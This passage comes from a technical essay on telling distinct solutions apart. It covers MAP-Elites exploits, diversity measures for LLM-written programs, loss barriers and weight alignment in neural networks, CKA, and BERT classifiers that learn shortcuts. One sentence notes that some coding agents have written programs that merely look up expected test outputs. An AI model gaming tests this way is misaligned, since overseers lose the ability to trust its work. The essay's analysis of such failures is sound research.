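Deleting the less fit of two solutions in a cell is harmless if they are interchangeable, but it is a problem if the fitter one is an exploit, an unintended solution that takes advantage of a loophole in the objective. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many such cases from researchers. In one, Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures made of blocks to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some runs produced tall towers that scored well without moving.

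Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times better without ever learning to jump. They had large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so that the foot swung high into the air.

Suppose someone ran this second version with MAP-Elites, using the number of blocks and the distance travelled sideways as features. A real jumper with a score of 7 and a falling pole with a score of 70 could easily land in the same cell. MAP-Elites keeps only the highest scorer in each cell, so the pole would end up there whichever was found first. The cell would be filled either way, so the number of filled cells wouldn't show that the only intended solution had been lost.

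Body height would have separated the 15 cm jumper from the pole if the bins had been narrow enough, but it would not protect a tall creature that really jumps. Time spent off the ground might not separate jumpers from the pole, because the pole may also be briefly airborne after the kick. The most promising feature is probably how far the centre of gravity rises above its starting height. The centre of gravity rises several centimetres in a jump, doesn't rise at all in a motionless tower, and mostly drops in a fall. But anyone who had thought of that feature beforehand could have used it as the objective. Krcah found the trick by watching the creatures after the scores looked too good.

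Features can also reveal unexpected solutions. Lehman and colleagues describe using MAP-Elites to search for fast gaits for a six-legged robot. The features were the fractions of time each foot touched the ground. The researchers expected the cell for no foot contact to stay empty, but the algorithm filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This gait survived because it did not have to compete with ordinary walking, and the researchers could find it by its position in the grid. If the features had been speed and body tilt, the gait might not have stood out, or a faster one might have replaced it.

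### Learned features

A program might find important features that people overlook. Hagg and colleagues tested this with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. They trained it on polygon images and used the compressed numbers in Voronoi-Elites in place of area and circumference. With two learned numbers, the archive was about as diverse as with the two hand-picked features, and the shapes were more symmetric. With five or ten, symmetry fell, but diversity was around 50% higher than for any other method they tested.

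That gain may come more from the number of features than from how they were chosen. With two features each, learned and hand-picked sets were equally good for diversity, and the team did not try five or ten hand-picked features. Still, few people could list ten useful features of a polygon, which is a reasonable argument for learning them. One drawback, Hagg notes, is that nobody can directly tell what a learned feature represents, so an engineer can't easily say what shapes are missing from an empty region of the archive.

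In later tests, he used a related network both to compare shapes and to generate them. Searching the original 16 genes gave more diverse sets than searching the network's compressed numbers, with pure diversity of 54.1 against 32.4 in one pair of examples. He concludes that such networks are better used to judge similarity than as the only source of new designs. Their training data can still limit how well they judge similarity. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), which applies quality diversity to sounds, notes that features from supervised classifiers can inherit biases from the data, while hand-made features can miss important relationships.

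An image of a creature's body would not show whether it jumps or falls. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) describes behaviour using features derived from a policy's occupancy measure. A policy is the rule that chooses a robot's actions, and its occupancy measure records how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. Two policies are close if these records are similar. Somersaulting and jumping with the same body should differ clearly on this measure, unless the compression into a few features loses the difference. Comparing Krcah's creatures would require something more, because their bodies evolved too, and there is no obvious way to match the joint positions of a squat jumper with those of a pole-shaped creature.

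## Generated programs compared by text, syntax and execution

Programs are easier to compare than evolved bodies, because any two that accept the same inputs can be run on them side by side. Comparing programs became a practical need when language models (neural networks that generate text) began to write code. A model can write dozens of programs for one task within minutes, and someone who wants variety needs a way to count the different ones without reading them all.

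### Three programs that sort a list

Each of these Python functions takes a list of numbers and returns it in ascending order:

```python
# P
def f(items):
    out = []
    for x in items:
        i = len(out)
        while i > 0 and out[i-1] > x:
            i -= 1
        out.insert(i, x)
    return out

# Q
def f(nums):
    res = []
    for n in nums:
        k = len(res)
        while k > 0 and res[k-1] > n:
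            k -= 1
        res.insert(k, n)
    return res

# R
def f(items):
    if len(items) < 2:
        return list(items)
    m = len(items) // 2
    a, b = f(items[:m]), f(items[m:])
    out, i, j = [], 0, 0
    while i < len(a) and j < len(b):
        if a[i] <= b[j]:
            out.append(a[i]); i += 1
        else:
            out.append(b[j]); j += 1
    return out + a[i:] + b[j:]
```

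P and Q both use insertion sort, which takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among the earlier ones. They differ only in their variable names. R uses mergesort, which splits the list in half, sorts the halves in the same way and merges them.

| Compared by | Groups | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | P / Q / R | 3 |
| Syntax tree, ignoring variable names | P, Q / R | 2 |
| Outputs on lists of ordinary numbers | P, Q, R | 1 |
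| Running time on 1,000 numbers | P, Q / R | 2 |

A syntax tree records how the parts of a program nest, such as which lines belong to a loop. P and Q have the same tree once every variable has a standard name. But trees can differ when the same step is written differently, so replacing `k -= 1` with `k = k - 1` in Q would give it a different tree from P.

The number of times a program compares two elements of the list is a simple proxy for its running time. When the numbers from 1 to 1,000 are in descending order, P and Q make 499,500 comparisons and R makes 5,044. When they are already in ascending order, P and Q make only 999, while R makes 4,932. Someone who sorts ten numbers at a time would notice no difference in either case, and could reasonably count all three programs as one.

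### Scoring 32 programs at a time

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measured how much variety language models produce on 108 open-ended programming tasks. They took problems from programming competitions and removed the description of what to compute, leaving only the input format, an example input and the function's name and arguments. In one task, the input is up to 30 sets of four real numbers. A model might add up each set, or treat it as two points on a map and return the distance between them.

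For each task, a model wrote 32 programs, which makes 3,456 for each combination of model and prompt. The team ran every program on the task's test inputs, of which there were at least ten. A program is valid if it returns something on every test without an error. Two valid programs are semantically the same if their outputs match on every test. The main score is then

effective semantic diversity = (number of different behaviours among valid programs) / (number of programs generated)

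If 20 of 32 programs are valid and show 12 different behaviours between them, the score is 12/32 = 0.375. A broken program lowers the score as much as a duplicate does.

"Effective" refers to this quality threshold, which is low. A model that wrote 32 functions returning the constants 1 to 32, whatever the input, would get a perfect score of 1. The tasks have no right answer, so those programs don't count as failures. The score is good evidence of how many different working programs a model writes, but weaker evidence of how many useful ones.

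For comparison, Shypula and colleagues also measured variety in form:

- *Lexical diversity* counts distinct runs of four tokens (words or symbols) in the program text, with an adjustment for the number that chance would produce.
- *Syntactic diversity* takes two programs, renames their variables to a standard set and cuts their syntax trees into pieces four levels high. It divides the number of distinct pieces by the total number of pieces.
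- *Neural diversity* compares the numerical representations that a neural network trained on code gives to the two programs.

These measures score pairs of programs rather than sorting programs into groups. Even two identical trees get a nonzero syntactic score. Every piece of P's tree also occurs in Q's, so that pair would score at most 0.5. The maximum score, for programs with no piece in common, is 1.

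### Less varied in form, more varied in behaviour

The comparison covered 19 models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, including the Tulu models, which other developers made by training Llama models further. Some were base models, trained only to continue text. Others had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. The rest were preference-tuned, or trained also on judgements of which answers are better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, while reinforcement learning (RL) has the model generate answers and reinforces those that score well.

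The table gives the difference from SFT models in standard deviations (Cohen's d). A positive number means that the preference-tuned models scored higher.

| Measure | DPO | RL | All preference-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of valid programs | 0.51 (not significant) | 3.19 | 0.97 |
| Effective semantic diversity | 0.39 (not significant) | 2.49 | 0.77 |
| Syntactic diversity | −0.90 | −2.43 | −1.30 |
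| Lexical diversity | −0.63 | −1.20 | −0.83 |
| Neural diversity | −1.52 | −2.29 | −1.86 |

Preference-tuned models look less diverse when their programs are compared by text, but more diverse when compared by execution. The gain in execution diversity comes mainly from RL. The evidence for this gain is consistent but limited to a few comparisons. Its p-value of 0.004 is the smallest the statistical test can give with nine pairs, which probably come from three Tulu models with three prompts each.

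Shypula and colleagues attribute the gain to quality. Preference-tuned models write more valid programs, which more than makes up for a higher rate of duplicates among them. Suppose an SFT model writes 12 valid programs out of 32, with 10 different behaviours, and an RL model writes 20, with 13 different behaviours. Effective diversity rises from 0.31 to 0.41, while the share of valid programs that are distinct falls from 83% to 65%. Someone who pays for every program should prefer the RL model, but someone who can generate as many programs as they like and easily discard the invalid ones might prefer the SFT model.

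Comparing only valid programs needs a different formula, because dividing the number of distinct behaviours by the number of programs lowers the score of larger samples. A model that produces only two behaviours, equally often, scores 0.2 with 10 programs and 0.02 with 100. The share of program pairs that behave differently changes much less, from 0.56 to 0.51. The team used this pairwise measure for valid programs and found that preference-tuned models generally produced more duplicates than SFT models.

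The paper gives two versions of the pairwise formula, which compare valid programs in the same way but treat broken ones differently. In one, a valid program and a broken one count as a differing pair, so a set of 16 identical valid programs and 16 broken ones scores 0.52. In the other, which the paper uses for natural-language tasks, the same set scores zero.

The loss of variety in text and syntax is also less clear among valid programs. Two of the comparisons between training methods showed no significant difference in syntax (p = 0.43 and 0.47) or in text (p = 0.82 and 0.95). Some of the variety in text and syntax that SFT models show overall may therefore come from programs that fail in many different ways. According to the paper's abstract, preference tuning reduces syntactic diversity while preserving semantic diversity. This seems to fit the full set of programs better than the valid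 ones.

Invalid programs also distort neural diversity. In a test with three Llama 3.1 models, the base model had the highest neural diversity even though very few of its programs were valid. The loss of lexical variety does not occur in every kind of text. In creative writing, where a language model judged quality and similarity, preference-tuned models scored higher than SFT models on both lexical diversity (d = 1.48) and effective semantic diversity (d = 1.54).

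### What matching outputs can show

One differing output proves that two programs compute different functions, but matching outputs on a test set don't prove that they compute the same one. A fourth sorting program could be `return sorted(set(items))`, which also deletes repeated numbers. It agrees with P, Q and R on every list without repeats, so a test set containing only such lists would group this unintended solution with the three intended ones. A program that only looks up the expected outputs, as some coding agents have written, would fall into the same group.

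Even P and R differ on some inputs. Python uses the value `nan` ("not a number") for undefined results such as infinity minus infinity, and every greater-than or less-than comparison with `nan` is false. Given the list [nan, 1], P returns [nan, 1] and R returns [1, nan]. Whether this makes them two solutions depends on whether `nan` occurs in the data.

Shypula and colleagues accept this limitation because missing an edge case can only make their diversity score too low. That is sensible for measuring variety, but mistaking two different programs for the same one would be much more serious when checking whether generated code is safe to use.

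The comparison can also wrongly split one solution into two. It includes each output's type, so a program that returns 3 and one that returns 3.0 count as different. In a second experiment, only lists of fewer than 1,000 integers counted as valid. Preference-tuned models still had higher effective diversity than SFT models (d = 1.04) and lower syntactic diversity (d = −0.95), so differences between number types do not explain the main result.

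More tests reduce merging errors, but no general method can rule them out, because program equivalence is undecidable, as Yanofsky noted. For this reason, *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) also settles for comparing outputs on a set of tests. The proof is short:

1. Take any program M, and write a program A that runs M and then returns 0.
2. Write a program B that returns 0 at once.
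3. A and B compute the same function if and only if M eventually stops.
4. A method that could decide equivalence for every pair of programs could therefore decide whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this.

The argument rules out a single procedure that works for all pairs of programs, but it is still possible to prove that two particular programs are equivalent. This is easy for P and Q, because renaming the variables in one gives the other. The same obstacle arises when running a program that takes a long time, because waiting cannot distinguish a slow program from one that will never finish. In practice people set a time limit, and Shypula and colleagues' prompts ask for programs that finish within 30 seconds.

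### When a language model is the judge

Execution also requires suitable test inputs and a secure place to run unknown code. *Functional Entropy* (2026) instead asks a language model whether two programs are functionally equivalent and groups programs by the model's answers, to predict whether generated code is correct. If a task has one right behaviour and the generated programs fall into many groups, most of the groups must be wrong. Variety therefore suggests errors on such tasks, although users want it on Shypula and colleagues' open-ended tasks.

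*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) gives two ways to turn such groups into a confidence score between 0 and 1. For one program and m further samples, the simpler score is (m + 1 − number of groups)/m, so five programs in three groups score (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5, whatever the group sizes. The other score uses entropy, which takes group sizes into account. Groups of three, one and one score 0.41, while groups of two, two and one score 0.34, because no single behaviour has a majority.

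*Functional Entropy* tested the reliability of its judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, by comparing the judge's groups with the results of running the programs. Cluster purity, usually the share of items that match the majority of their group, exceeded 93% on both benchmarks for all four models that wrote the code. So the judge rarely merged programs that behaved differently. But the check could not detect wrong splits. A judge that put every program in its own group would reach 100% purity, and if the judge separates two programs with matching outputs, it may have made a mistake or noticed a real difference that the tests missed, like the one between P and R.

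The alternative in that study, a model trained to decide whether one text implies another, put nearly all programs in a single group. Asking specifically about function worked clearly better. Shypula and colleagues had less success using GPT-4o mini to judge how similar two programs are. Its scores mostly followed temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, and did not seem to reflect quality. The two findings are compatible because grading similarity is a different task from deciding equivalence.

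A language model can also write the test inputs, with the programs then compared by running them. In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025), a model writes several programs and several test inputs, and the system groups programs whose outputs match exactly. The system returns a program from the largest group if that group contains a large enough share of the programs, and otherwise returns nothing. With ten programs and a threshold of 60%, at least six must agree. If six programs wrongly delete repeated numbers and no test list contains a repeat, the system could still return one of them with apparent confidence.

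The benchmark *NoveltyBench* (2025) groups texts that cannot be executed, such as jokes, stories and advice, by their use to a reader. Whether two answers differ depends on what the second would offer someone who has already seen the first. According to *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025), NoveltyBench has 100 hand-picked prompts and 1,000 from real conversations with chatbots. A model answers each prompt ten times, and a smaller language model, DeBERTa, sorts the answers into classes. The number of classes is the novelty score.

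*String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a second score, which combines novelty with quality. An answer's quality rating counts only if the answer belongs to a new class, and each later answer has 0.8 times the weight of the one before, because readers lose patience. Three different answers rated 5 get an overall score of 5. If only the third repeats an earlier answer, the score is 3.7, and if only the second does, it is 3.4.

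Both scores depend on the classifier. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) reports training it on 1,000 of 1,100 hand-labelled pairs of answers, which leaves at most 100 for testing. An accuracy of 80% on 100 pairs would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. A classifier that is right 90% of the time would also misjudge four or five pairs on average if it compared all 45 pairs among ten answers.

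## Retrained neural networks whose weights differ

The weights of a trained neural network are a long list of numbers. Training the same architecture twice usually produces two lists with no visible resemblance, even when the runs differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. If both networks score equally well, it is unclear whether training has found one solution or two.

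Much of the difference in weights may not affect what the networks compute, because reordering and rescaling hidden units leaves the function unchanged, as it did for the small networks A, B and D. A large network has too many orderings to count one by one. A layer of 512 units can be ordered in 512! ways, or about 10^1166, and six such layers in about 10^6999 ways.

Training does not favour any one ordering of a network's hidden units. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that the usual ways of drawing starting weights treat all hidden units alike, and that if the units are reordered before training, gradient descent produces the same final weights in the new order. So even two runs that learned exactly the same 512 features would have only a 1 in 512! chance of storing them in the same order.

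This makes raw distance between weights nearly useless as a criterion. For any two lists of weights a and b,

|a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2a·b

If the weights vary around zero, the last term is close to zero for two unrelated networks. It is also close to zero for a network and a randomly shuffled copy of itself, because the shuffle pairs almost every weight with an unrelated one. Both distances are about 1.41 times |a|, so a threshold low enough to separate unrelated networks also separates a network from its shuffled copy, which is a splitting error.

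Removing the differences in scale is fairly easy, and easier than undoing a shuffle. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, rescales every ReLU unit so that its incoming weights have length 1, and moves the leftover factor into the next layer. This turns network D into A.

### The loss barrier

Another approach is to examine the networks that lie between two weight settings, much as the hill-valley test does for two peaks. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between them exceeds a weighted average of the losses at its ends:

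B = max over λ from 0 to 1 of { L(λθ₁ + (1−λ)θ₂) − [λL(θ₁) + (1−λ)L(θ₂)] }

In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) call two networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂ linearly mode connected if their losses, L(θ₁) and L(θ₂), are about equal and the barrier between them is about zero. The loss L is the average error on some dataset.

Like distance, the barrier can be large between networks that differ only by a symmetry, unless the symmetry is accounted for first. A and B are two orderings of one network, yet the network halfway between them always outputs zero, which gives a barrier of (0 + 1 + 4)/3 ≈ 1.67 in mean squared error on the three training points. The barrier between A and D is only 0.026, but it would be about 104,000 if D's first incoming weight were 1,000 instead of 2, with the outgoing weight reduced to match. *Optimizer-Induced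 Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that, in general, linear connectivity typically fails for raw weights and often appears once symmetries have been taken into account.

### Lining up the units

Alignment means reordering one network's units to match the other's before drawing the line. This changes the path between the networks but not what either computes. One common method, weight matching, needs no data:

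1. For each pair of units, one from each network, multiply their corresponding weights and add up the products. A high total means that the units have similar weights.
2. Find the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest overall total.
3. Reorder the second network's units accordingly, moving their incoming and outgoing weights together.
4. In a deeper network, go through the layers repeatedly, because reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next.

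In network A, the two units have weights (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and in network B they have (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The dot products of the paired units' weights add up to 0 if B's units stay in order and 4 if they are swapped. The method chooses the larger total, so it swaps them, which makes B identical to A and removes the barrier. For deep networks, Theus and colleagues note that finding the best pairing is NP-hard, so in practice the algorithm looks for a good pairing that may not be the best.

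In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that barriers arise between separately trained networks because their units are ordered differently. They proposed that if the networks are wide enough, some reordering brings the solutions found by gradient descent into a single basin, a connected region of low loss. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) introduced three alignment algorithms and found no barrier between separately trained ResNets, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They also gave a counterexample, so the conjecture can't hold for every network.

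Reordering turned out not to be enough for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Transformers have further symmetries:

- Each layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. After a rewriting of the normalisation steps, someone can rotate this whole list as long as every matrix that reads from it or writes to it compensates.
- Attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in the input, use their query and key matrices only as a product. Multiplying one by an invertible matrix and adjusting the other to cancel it leaves the product unchanged. The same holds for the value and output matrices.
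- The heads within a layer can come in any order, as can the units of the ordinary hidden layers.

Theus and colleagues trained vision transformers with four random seeds, so their networks differ in just the way the original question requires. They also trained two small language models in the style of GPT-2. Their best method, learned matching, starts from weight matching and then adjusts the alignment by gradient descent to lower the loss of networks between the two originals. The barriers were:

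| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Whether the same networks count as connected or separate therefore depends on which symmetries the search includes and how effective the search is. In the experiments, learned matching hardly changed the orderings that weight matching had found. Most of the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation of the residual stream.

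Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the method by transforming both networks instead of one. For two Pythia language models with 6.9 billion parameters, the barrier on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, fell from 3.74 to 0.18. For two OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, it fell from 8.10 to 1.53. To calculate the barrier, they subtract the plain average of the two networks' losses instead of the weighted average, which makes little difference when the losses are close. The Pythia result is weaker evidence about random seeds, because each Pythia pair consists of one model trained on the original data and one trained on a version with duplicates removed.

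The low Pythia figure is also partly due to the search. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. The two original models have perplexities of about 13 on WikiText, and the network halfway between them has 15.7 after alignment, compared with 558 before. But a network only a tenth of the way along the aligned line has 9.7, much better than either original. Li and Shen learned the alignment on WikiText's training portion, so the search probably fitted the networks in between to that kind of text. The loss rises by about 0.48 from these better networks near the ends to the middle, well above 0.18.

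### What a zero barrier shows

A zero barrier between two networks means that mixing their weights does not worsen the loss on one dataset, which is what someone who wants to merge them needs to know. It doesn't show that the two networks compute the same function, or even that the merged network keeps its abilities on other data. Li and Shen's suggestion that connectivity means networks "converge to functionally similar solutions" therefore seems too strong. In their own results for Pythia models with one billion parameters, the aligned barrier on WikiText was only 0.23, but the merged network answered 64.4% of the SciQ science questions correctly, compared with 83.9% for the original.

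The barrier between two networks can be zero even when they compute different functions, as with the small networks A and C, which compute |x| and x. Suppose the right answer is x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. On the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, both networks then have a mean squared error of 1, because they are wrong by equal amounts in opposite directions. The network halfway between them computes relu(x), so it is right on all five. Along the line from A to C, the loss falls and then rises back to 1, so the barrier is zero. A and C therefore meet the definition of linear mode connectivity, although they give opposite answers for −2 and −1.

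This can happen in large networks too. Bürgin and colleagues prove that, for convex losses with bounded slope, the barrier is small whenever the outputs of the networks in between stay close to a weighted average of the two original networks' outputs. The proof does not require the two originals to have similar outputs. Averaging the predictions of two different classifiers often works well, and a network whose weights lie between theirs may do something similar.

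*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that averaging the weights of two sufficiently wide networks, without first reordering their neurons, produces a network with test accuracy comparable to the originals. One possible reason is that a wide network has room for both computations. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) studies merged networks in which the two models' computations run approximately independently. In that case, a low loss barrier between the two original models would be poor evidence that they had found the same solution.

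A positive barrier is also inconclusive, since a better alignment might remove it. In the vision experiments, weight matching left a barrier of 0.36 between networks, but learned matching left none between the same networks. However, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) notes that linear connectivity does not always hold outside computer vision, and derives examples of real failures. Some barriers occur between networks that behave differently, such as the fine-tuned language classifiers in the next section.

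Counting networks by their barriers also raises the problem of transitivity. If alignment connects network 1 to network 2 and network 2 to network 3, combining the two alignments may still leave a barrier between 1 and 3. Theus and colleagues cite Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, who argue that weight matching carries over better from pair to pair than methods that learn an alignment from the loss, because the latter may overfit to the loss surface around one pair. The method that finds the lowest barriers therefore isn't necessarily the best one for counting.

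### How often the predictions differ

Classifiers can be compared more directly by their disagreement, the share of inputs to which two networks assign different top classes. This measure doesn't use the weights, so it needs no alignment.

The accuracies of two classifiers limit how often they can disagree, but the range is often wide. The classifiers must disagree wherever exactly one is right, and can otherwise disagree only where both are wrong. Li and Shen's two largest vision transformers classify 85.82% and 82.97% of the test images correctly, so they must disagree on at least 2.85% of the images and could disagree on as many as 31.21%. For two networks with equal accuracy, the lower limit is zero.

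A pair's place in this range matters when building an ensemble, a group of networks that vote on each answer. Suppose three networks are each 80% accurate. If they make identical mistakes, the vote is also 80% accurate and two of them are redundant. If no two are wrong on the same input, the vote is always right. The outcome-level criterion groups the three networks together in both cases, which would be a merging error in the second.

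Networks that agree closely on the available data may disagree on other data. Bürgin and colleagues study networks in which the designer permanently fixes some weights so that the hidden units are no longer interchangeable. This sometimes makes each unit learn the same feature in every run, so that the networks don't need to be aligned. But a unit that receives no input from one pixel may recover its value from neighbouring pixels, which are almost always similar. The units are then still interchangeable in practice on ordinary images, and different runs can give the same feature to different units. Networks that differ in this way can agree closely on the available images but disagree on an image whose neighbouring pixels aren't similar.

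### Comparing the activations inside

Disagreement says nothing about how the networks reach their answers. Representational similarity measures compare the activations of hidden layers on the same inputs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a widely used measure, and its linear version works as follows. Put each network's activations in a table with one row per input and one column per hidden unit, and subtract from each column its average. Call the tables X and Y. Then

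CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In words, CKA asks whether pairs of inputs that have similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other. It runs from 0 to 1.

The measures give conflicting results even for very small networks. The following table compares network A with each of the other four. The barriers use the three training points, while disagreement and CKA use the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. For classification, a positive output counts as one class and a zero or negative output as the other.

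| Measure | A and B | A and C | A and D | A and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distance | 2.83 | 2 | 1.12 | 2 |
| Barrier between raw weights | 1.67 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Barrier after reordering and rescaling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disagreement | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Only C computes a different function from A, and disagreement is the only measure that detects this. CKA gives A and C a perfect score because their hidden layers are identical. It gives lower scores when A is compared with D or E, which compute the same function as A. Kutomanov's measure, which compares units by the inputs that activate them, would correctly find no difference between the hidden layers of A and D, but it would also find none between those of A and C.

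D's score depends on which changes to the activations a measure ignores. CKA ignores reordering, rotation and uniform scaling of the whole layer, but not the scaling of a single unit. A measure could instead ignore every invertible linear change, on the grounds that the next layer could undo it. Klabunde and colleagues report an objection from Kornblith and others that if a layer has more units than there are inputs in the comparison, such a measure treats all full-rank representations as equivalent. Invertible linear changes to the activations also affect how a network trains.

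*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that networks can compute the same function with different hidden representations in more than a few toy cases. It analyses two-layer linear networks, which compute W₂·W₁·x with no ReLU between the layers. W₁ holds the hidden units' incoming weights and W₂ their outgoing weights. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with Q·W₁ and W₂ with W₂·Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged but can change the hidden activations. Inputs irrelevant to the task add further freedom. In one demonstration, the network places a set of items correctly in a hierarchy while their hidden activations form the shape of an elephant.

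Three networks with two inputs and two hidden units are enough to show both directions:

| Network | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| F | x₁ and 0 | x₁ |
| G | x₁ and 10x₂ | x₁ |
| H | x₁ and 10x₂ | x₂ |

F and G always produce identical outputs, but the CKA between them is only about 0.01 on the four inputs whose coordinates are each 1 or −1. On the same inputs, the CKA between G and H is exactly 1, although their outputs differ on two of the four. The CKA between F and G is low because G's second hidden unit carries a large signal that has no effect on G's output. H's outputs differ from G's because H outputs that signal.

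Braun and colleagues also work out when representations do reflect the task. Noise in the weights distinguishes F from G. If the weight from the second hidden unit to the output is wrong by 0.1, F's output doesn't change, while G's changes by 1, as much as the signal itself. Good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs aren't enough to ensure that representations reflect the task, because F and G give the same output for any input. Simulations by Braun and colleagues suggest that the same principles hold for nonlinear networks.

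In linear networks that solve a task with the smallest possible weights, the training data fully determine how similar the hidden activations of any two inputs are. Two such networks trained on the same task therefore have a CKA of 1 on the training inputs, whatever their seeds. Many training methods penalise large weights, which moves networks towards such solutions but may not get them all the way there. Without such a penalty, a low CKA between two retrained networks is weak evidence that they have learned different functions. G's CKA with F, for example, is 0.01 only because G carries a signal it never uses.

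## Language classifiers with equal test scores and different rules

Retraining a network can change the rule it follows without changing its test score. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 classifiers that did almost equally well on the usual test but differed widely on sentences built to expose a shortcut. They started every run from the same pretrained weights of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and fine-tuned it (trained it further for one task). The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

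The task was natural language inference. A classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. The training data came from MNLI, which has about 393,000 training pairs.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that classifiers trained on MNLI learn to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. This shortcut gives the right answer for the first of these pairs and the wrong one for the second:

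- "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer".
- "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors".

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a test built by filling sentence templates with different nouns and verbs. Ten templates test the shared-words shortcut, and each produces 1,000 pairs. The shortcut gives the right answer on pairs from five of these templates and the wrong answer on pairs from the other five. HANS also tests two narrower shortcuts, one that accepts any hypothesis that is an unbroken run of words from the premise and one that accepts any complete phrase or clause of the premise. It counts both contradiction and neutral as "non-entailment".

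A classifier that always used the shared-words shortcut would get 5,000 of those 10,000 pairs right, the same as guessing. The two halves therefore need separate scores. These are the accuracies of the 100 networks:

| Test pairs | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, held out from training | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, shared words, entailment | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| HANS, shared words, non-entailment | 5% | 28% | 55% |
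| – of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – of these, passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Random guessing would get about half of the swapped pairs right. A score of 0% means the network labelled them all as entailment, just as the shortcut would. Other networks took some account of who did what to whom, so HANS scores separate at least two kinds of solution that MNLI scores do not. The number depends on how one divides the range from 0% to 66%. Even the best network is far from the intended solution, since a person with basic English would get nearly all of these pairs right.

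### Why the usual test missed the difference

The networks have similar answers on MNLI as well as similar scores. Two networks that are each 84% accurate could disagree on up to 32% of the pairs, but McCoy and colleagues found that any two of their networks disagreed on only 6.9% on average. All 100 networks got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 held-out pairs right and the same 526 wrong. If the functional criterion allowed disagreement on, say, 10% of pairs, it would group most of the networks together on this test. If it required identical answers, it would probably put nearly every network in its own group, and most of those splits would be unrelated to the shortcut.

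MNLI contains few pairs that could distinguish the rules. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* counts 2,158 training pairs that support the shared-words shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network could classify those correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation, without learning to use word order.

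If pairs that contradict the shortcut are equally rare in the held-out data, they make up about six or seven of its 9,815 pairs. Getting all of them wrong would lower a network's score by less than 0.1 percentage points, much less than the 1.2-point gap between the best and worst networks. A larger test set of the same kind would measure the score more precisely, but these pairs would still barely affect it. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data reduced the failures.

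### Two groups by straight lines, one by curved paths

HANS works only because someone thought of the shortcut first. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked whether the ordinary MNLI data could reveal the difference. They took the same 100 networks and examined the straight line between the weights of each pair:

1. Mix the two sets of weights in steps of a tenth, which gives nine networks between the originals.
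2. Measure the loss of all eleven on 512 held-out MNLI pairs.
3. Calculate the convexity gap, which is the highest loss barrier on any part of the line.
4. Sort the networks into groups with small gaps inside each group and larger gaps between groups.

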